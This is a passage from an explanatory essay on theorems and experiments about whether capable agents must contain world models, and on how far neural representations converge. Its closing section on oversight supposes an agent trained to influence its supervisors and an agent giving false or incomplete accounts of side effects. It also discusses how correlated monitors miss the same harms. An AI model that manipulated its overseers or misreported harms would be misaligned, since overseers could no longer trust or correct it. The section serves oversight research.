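The observer can build a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every transition. A goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1, with one subgoal for the first step and two for each attempt, so ten attempts require a depth of 21.

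### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 201 | 0.01 |

Halving the error takes goals about four times as deep, although for nearly optimal agents the error can shrink faster than this bound suggests. Deeper goals can also make up for a lower success rate. Under this bound, an agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal agent on goals of depth 101 must know as much as an optimal agent does at depth 51.

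The guarantee is weak for rare transitions. When P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be twice the probability itself, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the goals would have to be about 19,800 subgoals deep. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons may need to learn only the more common transitions. But rare events can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of a wood where one mushroom in a thousand is deadly. The failure rate counts how often the agent fails but does not measure how much harm a failure does.

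### Agents that look one step ahead

Myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state, need no such model. They only have to know which action is most likely to reach the desired states, not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability. They argue that if all actions had identical effects, every choice would be optimal whether the probability of reaching the desired states was 0.01 or 0.99, so nobody could infer that probability from the agent's choices.

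A myopic agent may still know something about its world. If a step up is more likely than a step left to reach the desired square, the agent has to prefer the step up, which reveals how the two probabilities rank. Longer goals reveal more because they let an observer compare different numbers of successes for the same transition and so estimate its probability.

### Recovering models from trained agents

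Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
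|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer training and deeper goals both improved the recovered model, but goals deeper than about 100 made little further difference. The remaining error may have come mostly from the agents' own estimates of the probabilities. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

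All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance is enough. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model known to be there, but it does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

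### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof requires the agent to choose the same action whenever it has the same goal and history. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent that sometimes chooses at random must also learn about its environment if its failure rate is below one half. At one half, the agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Below that, it must favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that never choose at random. With a depth of 51, a failure rate of 0.2 and P at 0.5, the largest possible error is about 0.21, compared with 0.11 in the original theorem.

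Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. With ten attempts, each goal in the original proof combines all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. The simpler goals offer only a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose P is 0.1 and the forager can aim either to succeed at its next attempt or to fail s times in a row. It should prefer the run of failures when s is 21 and the single success when s is 22, which together show that P is between 0.099 and 0.103. As the goal depth n increases, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n, which is faster than in the original bound.

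A further extension of the theorem covers partial observability, where the agent cannot see the true state of its environment. The theorem holds even for an agent that receives no useful observations, because the goals still refer to the true states and set no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all N attempts, so it needs to think only about its first step. If it knew P, a forager in complete darkness could therefore achieve such goals as often as any other agent, without ever knowing that it had done so.

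Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. In complete darkness, for example, every state looks the same, so an agent could achieve such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

### Competence as a series of bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a more general approach that works with observations. It proves selection theorems, which derive facts about an agent's internal structure from its performance on a family of tasks. The proofs reduce each task to a bet between two alternatives, only one of which can win.

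Suppose the right bet wins with probability ½ + m and the wrong one with probability ½ − m, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w. Its chance of winning is then 2mw lower than the best possible chance, ½ + m. Dividing the first by the second gives its regret as a share of the best achievable success:

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the right bet wins 90% of the time, a regret of 0.05 means the agent makes the wrong bet less than 6% of the time. If the right bet wins only 55% of the time, an agent with the same regret can make the wrong bet 27.5% of the time. Low regret therefore requires an agent to usually bet correctly when the odds are clear, but shows little about what it knows when they are close.

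Nayebi applies this to the goals that Richens and colleagues used, but requires regret to be low only on average, not for every goal. This condition is more realistic and allows for random choices, but the conclusion is also weaker. Part of the bound on the average error shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but the rest does not shrink and is always larger than the average regret. If the average regret is 5%, the theorem can't guarantee an average error below 0.05, however many attempts there are. An agent can keep its average regret low while knowing nothing about a few transitions.

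When the agent can't see the true state, the bets concern future observations. A test might be whether the forager will see a lit screen after two steps up. Winning these bets requires knowledge about what the agent can observe, so the forager in darkness no longer needs to know about states it can't tell apart.

Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities. A forager that correctly bets that a screen will be lit might think the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To find out which, an observer can offer a choice between betting on the screen and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose ten lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the screen will be lit with probability 0.72, the forager should prefer the screen to the first seven lotteries, which gives an estimate of 0.7. With K lotteries, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error is at most 2 × (average regret)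 + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 1%.

### What an agent must remember

If the latest observation does not identify the state, the agent may need to remember earlier ones. Suppose the forager has just seen a brown mushroom and could be in either of two woods. A step left leads home with probability 0.9 in one wood and 0.1 in the other. The forager has to bet on whether a step left will lead home.

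If the forager's memory is the same in both woods, it must bet the same way in both. Any bet that is right in one wood is wrong in the other, so its regret averages at least 0.44 across the two. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, its overall regret is at least 0.044. A forager with lower regret must therefore have a different memory in each wood. Nayebi proves this for any two histories that end with the same observation but call for clearly opposite bets.

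Other task families give related results. If the evaluation switches between hidden conditions that call for opposite bets, the agent's memory must track the current condition. Nayebi compares such variables to the role of emotions in animals, without claiming that the agent feels anything. When the tests fall into separate groups, the proof shows that memory must keep the distinctions each group requires. Nayebi calls this result "informational modularity", though a single undivided memory could also keep those distinctions.

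### When two agents must draw the same distinctions

The memory theorem sets a minimum, and two competent agents could still differ in what else they remember. Nayebi proves that their memories must sort histories into exactly the same groups if three conditions hold:

- Both agents' regret approaches zero on the same histories and tests.
- Whenever two histories differ in which bets they clearly favour, some test calls for opposite bets on them.
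- Neither memory separates histories that clearly favour the same bets.

The labels may still differ. One forager may store "north wood" where another stores "7", but each can be translated into the other.

The theorem depends heavily on the third condition, which competence does not guarantee. A forager that also remembered the size of every mushroom would bet just as well but violate the condition. In information bottleneck terms, low regret requires a memory to be nearly sufficient for the bets, but making it minimal requires something else, such as limited capacity or a penalty on rate. Nayebi suggests that the theorem may help explain why brains and artificial networks with similar tasks often develop similar representations. However, trained networks often retain details their tasks don't need, so real systems are unlikely to meet the third condition exactly.

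### Relevance by construction

These theorems are consistent with value equivalence, which lets an agent plan well with a model that ignores much of its environment. The results differ because they assume different goals. The goals in the proof by Richens and colleagues cover every transition, so every transition is relevant by construction.

In the forager's world, a full state includes the screen, so some of the goals require the screen to be lit after at most k of N steps, or after more than k. The forager cannot control the screen, but it has to choose the more likely alternative, so it needs to know how often the screen lights up. If none of the goals involved the screen, the proof would not show that the forager knew anything about it.

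*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for a narrower family of tasks, covering only actions that the agent can carry out with their intended effect, such as picking up a block within reach. If an agent is good at long goals involving those actions, its policy contains an accurate model of them, but the theorem implies nothing about other actions.

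Partial models can also make planning easier. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model predict the results of moving blocks on a table. In one version, the model first listed the possible moves, and the planner considered only those. With three blocks, this planner found a rewarding arrangement after 2.75 simulated searches on average, while a planner that considered every move found none in four. The comparison used only four runs of each method and does not test whether competence requires a partial model.

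With a single goal, the policy contains even less information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who sees the optimal policy for one reward in an unknown environment with S states and A actions. If all transition probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, the observer learns exactly S log₂ A bits about the environment. The proof uses the fact that almost every environment has only one optimal policy. All policies are equally likely to be that one by symmetry, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state also swaps which one is best.

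For a world with nine squares and four moves, this comes to 18 bits. That world has 288 independent transition probabilities, so 18 bits are too few to answer even one yes-or-no question about each. The amount is the same for any reward that differs between states, but what an observer learns from those bits depends on which states have the highest reward. An agent could know more than its policy reveals, but it doesn't need to know more to perform optimally.

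Nayebi states the general limit that no theorem of this kind can prove an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test, even if the agent knows every transition probability. Suppose the forager can look behind one of two trees each day, and mushrooms appear at random overnight. In one wood they appear behind both trees or neither, and in another behind exactly one. In both woods, looking behind either tree succeeds half the time. The woods differ only in what the forager would have found behind the other tree. That difference doesn't affect any goal it can pursue, so even perfect performance would not show that it knew which wood it was in.

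### Information in a policy and models inside an agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. An agent trained without an explicit world model must still learn how its environment works. If it is impossible to learn an environment's probabilities accurately, no agent can reliably achieve deep goals of this kind there. The conclusion follows from the theorem if "world model" means information that an observer can recover from the policy.

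This does not mean that the agent predicts the results of its actions before it acts. In principle, the forager could have a table listing the right first step for every either-or goal, and fixed routes back to the muddy square. An observer could calculate P from the table, but the forager would never calculate it or use it to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it.

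The recovered model may also differ from what the agent believes. The proof assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the procedure recovers the real probabilities. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal only according to its own internal model, the same procedure recovers that model, including any errors. A forager that believed P was 0.8 when it was 0.3 would switch at the wrong threshold, and an observer who assumed it was competent would be misled about P. Observers therefore need separate evidence of the agent's success before treating its choices as a guide to the world.

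Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it consults a model. They could change the part of its internal state that seems to encode P and see whether its choices change to match. The theorems do not establish where that information is or whether it is in one place. For the forager with the table, the information would be spread across thousands of entries, and changing one entry would affect the forager's choice for only one goal.

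## Will more capable agents have world models shaped around their goals?

The theorems about capable agents cover only distinctions that affect whether the agents achieve their goals. More capable agents will probably have more capacity, more varied goals and longer plans, and each is a reason to expect a less specialised world model. Such a model could leave out less of the world, or it could represent what it includes in more equal detail, and the first can happen without the second.

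### More capacity

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that if some representation is best for a training objective, a large network is more likely than a small one to get close to it, so large networks should end up with similar representations. They also propose that deep networks' bias towards simple solutions grows with size, which would keep large networks from using their extra capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

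The argument applies to networks that share an objective, or whose objectives favour the same representation. A larger network gets closer to the best representation for its own objective, which may leave things out. As the earlier example with three weighted features showed, extra capacity lets a system resolve all the features that matter to its objective, but representing anything else still brings no benefit. A bias towards simple solutions should, if anything, favour leaving out irrelevant detail.

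An agent with spare capacity can still retain irrelevant details, as language models do. But if nothing in training rewards accuracy about a detail, we have no reason to expect the agent to represent it reliably or use it in planning.

### More varied goals

Huh and colleagues' second reason is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so each added task narrows the choice. More goals also make more of the world relevant. For example, if each goal depends on a tenth of the world's features, chosen at random and independently of the other goals, the share of features that matter to none of n goals is 0.9ⁿ.

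Real goals overlap, so the decline would be slower. A forager who collects mushrooms, berries and firewood needs to know about paths, weather and daylight for all three. The last column of the table shows one kind of overlap, in which each goal still depends on a tenth of all features, but those features always come from the same 60%.

| Number of goals | Untouched features, if goals draw on all of them | Untouched features, if goals draw on the same 60% |
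|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 50% |
| 20 | 12% | 42% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 40% |

Variety therefore matters more than the number of goals. However many goals draw on the same 60% of features, the other 40% stay irrelevant.

Even when an agent's goals together draw on every feature, some features matter to more goals than others. With 50 independent goals, about 11% of features matter to two goals or fewer, and about 12% matter to eight or more. If a feature's importance is the number of goals that use it, each feature in the second group is at least four times as important as any in the first. An agent with many goals and limited capacity would omit very little but would still have reason to represent some features more finely than others.

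Huh and colleagues similarly limit their claim to systems optimised to do well on many tasks. They say a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts, or even with representations "detached from reality".

### Longer plans and unknown tasks

Long-term plans make many facts useful as means to a goal. A forager who has to eat all winter must consider next month's weather, which trees are starting to rot and the habits of other foragers, while one looking for a single meal can ignore them. The discount factor from the planning example determines how much distant rewards matter. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one. With a factor of 0.9, it has only 0.003%, so its causes are hardly worth modelling.

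This argument is an inference from how planning works, but it applies to almost any goal. It predicts that a capable agent will know about many things it does not value, though not that it will know everything about them. The forager may learn where badgers dig, because stepping in a hole can break an ankle, without knowing whether the badgers are healthy. An agent's long-term plans can therefore require it to model something, while its goals still determine which properties of that thing it models.

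Uncertainty about future tasks gives another reason to keep detail. Suppose storing a fact takes 1 unit of effort and would save 50 units if a later task required it. The fact is worth storing if the chance of needing it is above 2%. An agent that expects a wide range of tasks should therefore keep much that it has no present use for. It still has to choose what to keep, but now by how likely each fact is to be needed and how much would depend on it. It also need not store what it can look up later, as the just-in-time model of maze planning illustrates, so it has to record information at once only if that information will soon disappear.

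### Why capacity can stay scarce

An agent's capacity remains scarce as long as it has another valuable use. Memory that holds details about orchids could hold more mushroom sites, and time used to update beliefs about orchids could go into planning. More plentiful memory makes more details worth storing, but a detail with no benefit is not worth storing while that memory has any other valuable use. Huh and colleagues accept a version of this point. They expect efficient shortcuts to matter more if limits on energy and computing power hinder further growth.

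Data may be scarcer than memory. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that recordings of actions and their effects are expensive to collect in the physical world, while ordinary video is abundant. An agent cannot learn accurately about what it has rarely observed, and its goals influence what it observes. Its knowledge could therefore reflect its goals even if its memory were unlimited.

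Zhu holds that a model captures selected properties that suit its purpose, and that even a generalist agent's world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Like MuZero, the agent may be able to predict changes in its own compressed internal state instead of future observations such as camera images. Zhu calls such a state control-sufficient if an agent that uses it can earn as much expected reward, averaged over the environments and tasks it may face, as one with access to the full history of observations and actions. By this standard, an agent may drop any detail that never affects which action earns the most reward. A detail needed only in a rare task also adds little to the average reward, unless the reward at stake is very large.

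Training may fail to produce even a control-sufficient state. Zhu points out that an encoder that gives the same output for every situation makes the next internal state perfectly predictable but is useless. In less extreme cases, the encoder may keep features that are easy to predict and lose the ones that matter for control. An agent's world model may therefore be shaped around its training objective in ways that don't serve its goals.

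### Do the representations of different models converge?

If capable models trained for different purposes ended up with the same representation, purpose would seem to matter less. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision model's representation and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model's representation. The similarity score is the average share of the ten listed pictures whose captions are also listed.

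Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment. One of their results suggests that purpose matters. CLIP, a family of vision models trained with captions, aligned best with language models, but that alignment fell after further training to classify images.

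Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which similarity scores can rise without real convergence. Wider networks have more dimensions, which inflates measures based on all the distances between items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained.

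They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

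The correction may also remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85 for one family of language models, and they could predict that drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend stayed positive. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging in their overall structure.

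Agreement on neighbours depends on how many items are searched. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any vehicle, but in a large one, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose while the language model's is a caption about the same type of car. Shi and colleagues explain that part of the fall comes from the measure itself, because the ten nearest items are much closer together in a larger collection. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items, agreement stayed stable.

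The models thus share broad categories but differ in fine detail. Differences in purpose could explain this, but so could differences in input, since captions rarely mention a car's pose.

### Experiments that vary the task

Researchers have to change the task and keep the inputs the same to isolate the effect of purpose. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, using pictures that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. They trained pairs of networks on identical pictures and varied how much the two networks' tasks overlapped. In some pairs, one network learned shapes and the other digits, while at the other extreme both learned shape, digit and colour together. The networks' representations became more similar as the overlap increased. The number of labels also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800, so part of the increase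 in similarity may come from each network learning finer distinctions.

They also calculated the mutual information between overlap and similarity. It was 0.360 for overlap in data, 0.566 for overlap in tasks and 0.747 when both varied. The ranking is tentative, because the figure for tasks came from a single dataset and one type of network. Mutual information measures how closely two quantities are related, but not whether one rises or falls as the other increases. In two of the experiments that varied both kinds of overlap, similarity on familiar kinds of pictures fell as overlap increased.

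In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models using 22,248 pictures of objects. They reduced each model's pattern of similarities between the pictures to 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals and another that is high for food. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

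The median score for the whole collection was 0.22. The collection included 25 networks with the same design and training pictures, each trained on a different visual task. When these networks were grouped by type of task, the group averages were only 0.05 to 0.12. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and one trained to remove noise from pictures scored lowest. The score measures resemblance to the whole collection, so it does not directly show how much the 25 networks differed from one another. In smaller comparisons of broader training methods, the choice of method had no significant effect, which suggests that narrow tasks shape representations more than broad ones do.

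The same study gives little support to the argument from capacity. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy at recognising objects predicted its score. Dimensions that few other models shared contributed as much to a model's pattern of similarities as widely shared ones did. Mahner and colleagues describe convergence as "far from complete".

The best evidence for the argument from breadth comes from Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data identified the cities only by code numbers and included the answers to the questions, but not the coordinates. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities and saying whether two lines between cities crossed. Networks trained on one task arranged the cities very differently. The distance task produced thread-like structures,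 for example, while a task about angles produced a surface. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with a similarity score (CKA) of about 0.85 in most of the layers measured, even when they had no task in common.

All these tasks depended on the same coordinates. The experiment therefore shows that broader training makes networks represent a relevant variable in similar ways, but not that it makes them represent irrelevant variables. If the cities also had altitudes that didn't affect any answer, the networks could not have learned them, no matter how many such tasks they trained on.

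Training on many tasks also did not guarantee that a network would absorb new facts well. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on questions that included 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Park then used a simple decoder, fitted to the old cities, to estimate the locations of the new ones. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the further training included the distance task as when it did not. When Park included the invented cities from the start, the network represented them as well as any others. An agent with a good general model could therefore still store new information in a form that only one of its tasks can use.

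Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared world models in five simulated control tasks. Each model used a different fixed vision network and learned to predict that network's next output. Models based on three families of transformer developed similar internal structure, while one based on ResNet, an older design, remained different. They then joined the first half of one model to the second half of another, training only small adapters between them. The best combination solved 90% of the problems in an easy maze, where both original models solved 100%, and 62% in a harder task, where both solved at least 86%. Two other combinations solved 2% and 0% in the harder task. All the models learned to predict what would happen next, so the study shows that different designs can converge under one objective. It did not test whether different goals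 would produce different world models.

High similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random starting weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. In the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the computations that lead to a decision.

Even complete convergence would not show that goals had stopped shaping representations, because people may have built the models for similar purposes, so that the same details matter to all of them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, and Mahner and colleagues say that their collection favours systems suited to tasks people find useful. A decisive test would compare capable agents in the same environment with very different goals,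 and none of these experiments does that. The evidence so far suggests that capable agents will share a coarse model of what most goals require and differ in the details that help with only some goals.

### Consequences for oversight

The theory has several consequences for people who oversee AI systems. They are inferences, and the experiments described here do not test them directly.

An agent may fail to notice harm to things that its objective ignores. Suppose an agent manages a wood for its mushroom harvest and plans to drain a pond. If its world model does not include frogs, the agent will predict no harm to them, and even an honest report of side effects will omit them. If the model is only value equivalent, the agent may also answer questions about frogs falsely. Overseers therefore need to measure such harm without relying on the agent's predictions. They can also test whether those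 predictions change between situations that differ only in the frogs.

Sometimes the agent will contain the information without using it, as language models often do. Overseers could then find it with a probe, and further training might teach the agent to use it. If the information is missing, the agent needs new observations and a reason to learn from them. Adding frogs to the objective gives it that reason, but this approach works only for harms that someone has thought of.

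A second system could catch errors that the first one misses. Takahashi (2026) argues in a conceptual paper, *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, that different world models can detect errors that no single one can detect alone. Convergence would weaken this safeguard, and Li, Vu and colleagues warn that models with similar representations may make consistent errors. If two monitors each miss 10% of harms, only 1% of harms get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same harms. Since overlap in tasks and data is associated with similar representations, a monitor trained on different tasks and data should add more protection than another system of the same kind.

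The things an agent represents in detail may also be evidence of what it was trained to value. This evidence is weak by itself, because an agent may represent something in detail when it is useful as a means, varies widely or is correlated with something else that matters. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that training rewarded an agent for influencing its supervisors, and then finds that the agent has a detailed model of them. Suppose also that 90% of agents trained this way would have such a model. If only 10% of other agents would, the probability rises to 50%. If 60% of other agents would, because knowing about supervisors helps with many tasks, it rises only to 14%. This kind of evidence should therefore become less informative as agents become more general, since they will have more reasons to represent any given thing in detail.

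Developers could learn more by training two agents of the same design on the same observations and changing only the suspected part of the objective. If the agents consistently differed in how finely they represented their supervisors, the objective would be the likely cause. But this difference would reflect what training had rewarded, which may not be what the agents now pursue. Representations can outlast the training that produced them, as in the earlier experiments on post-training.
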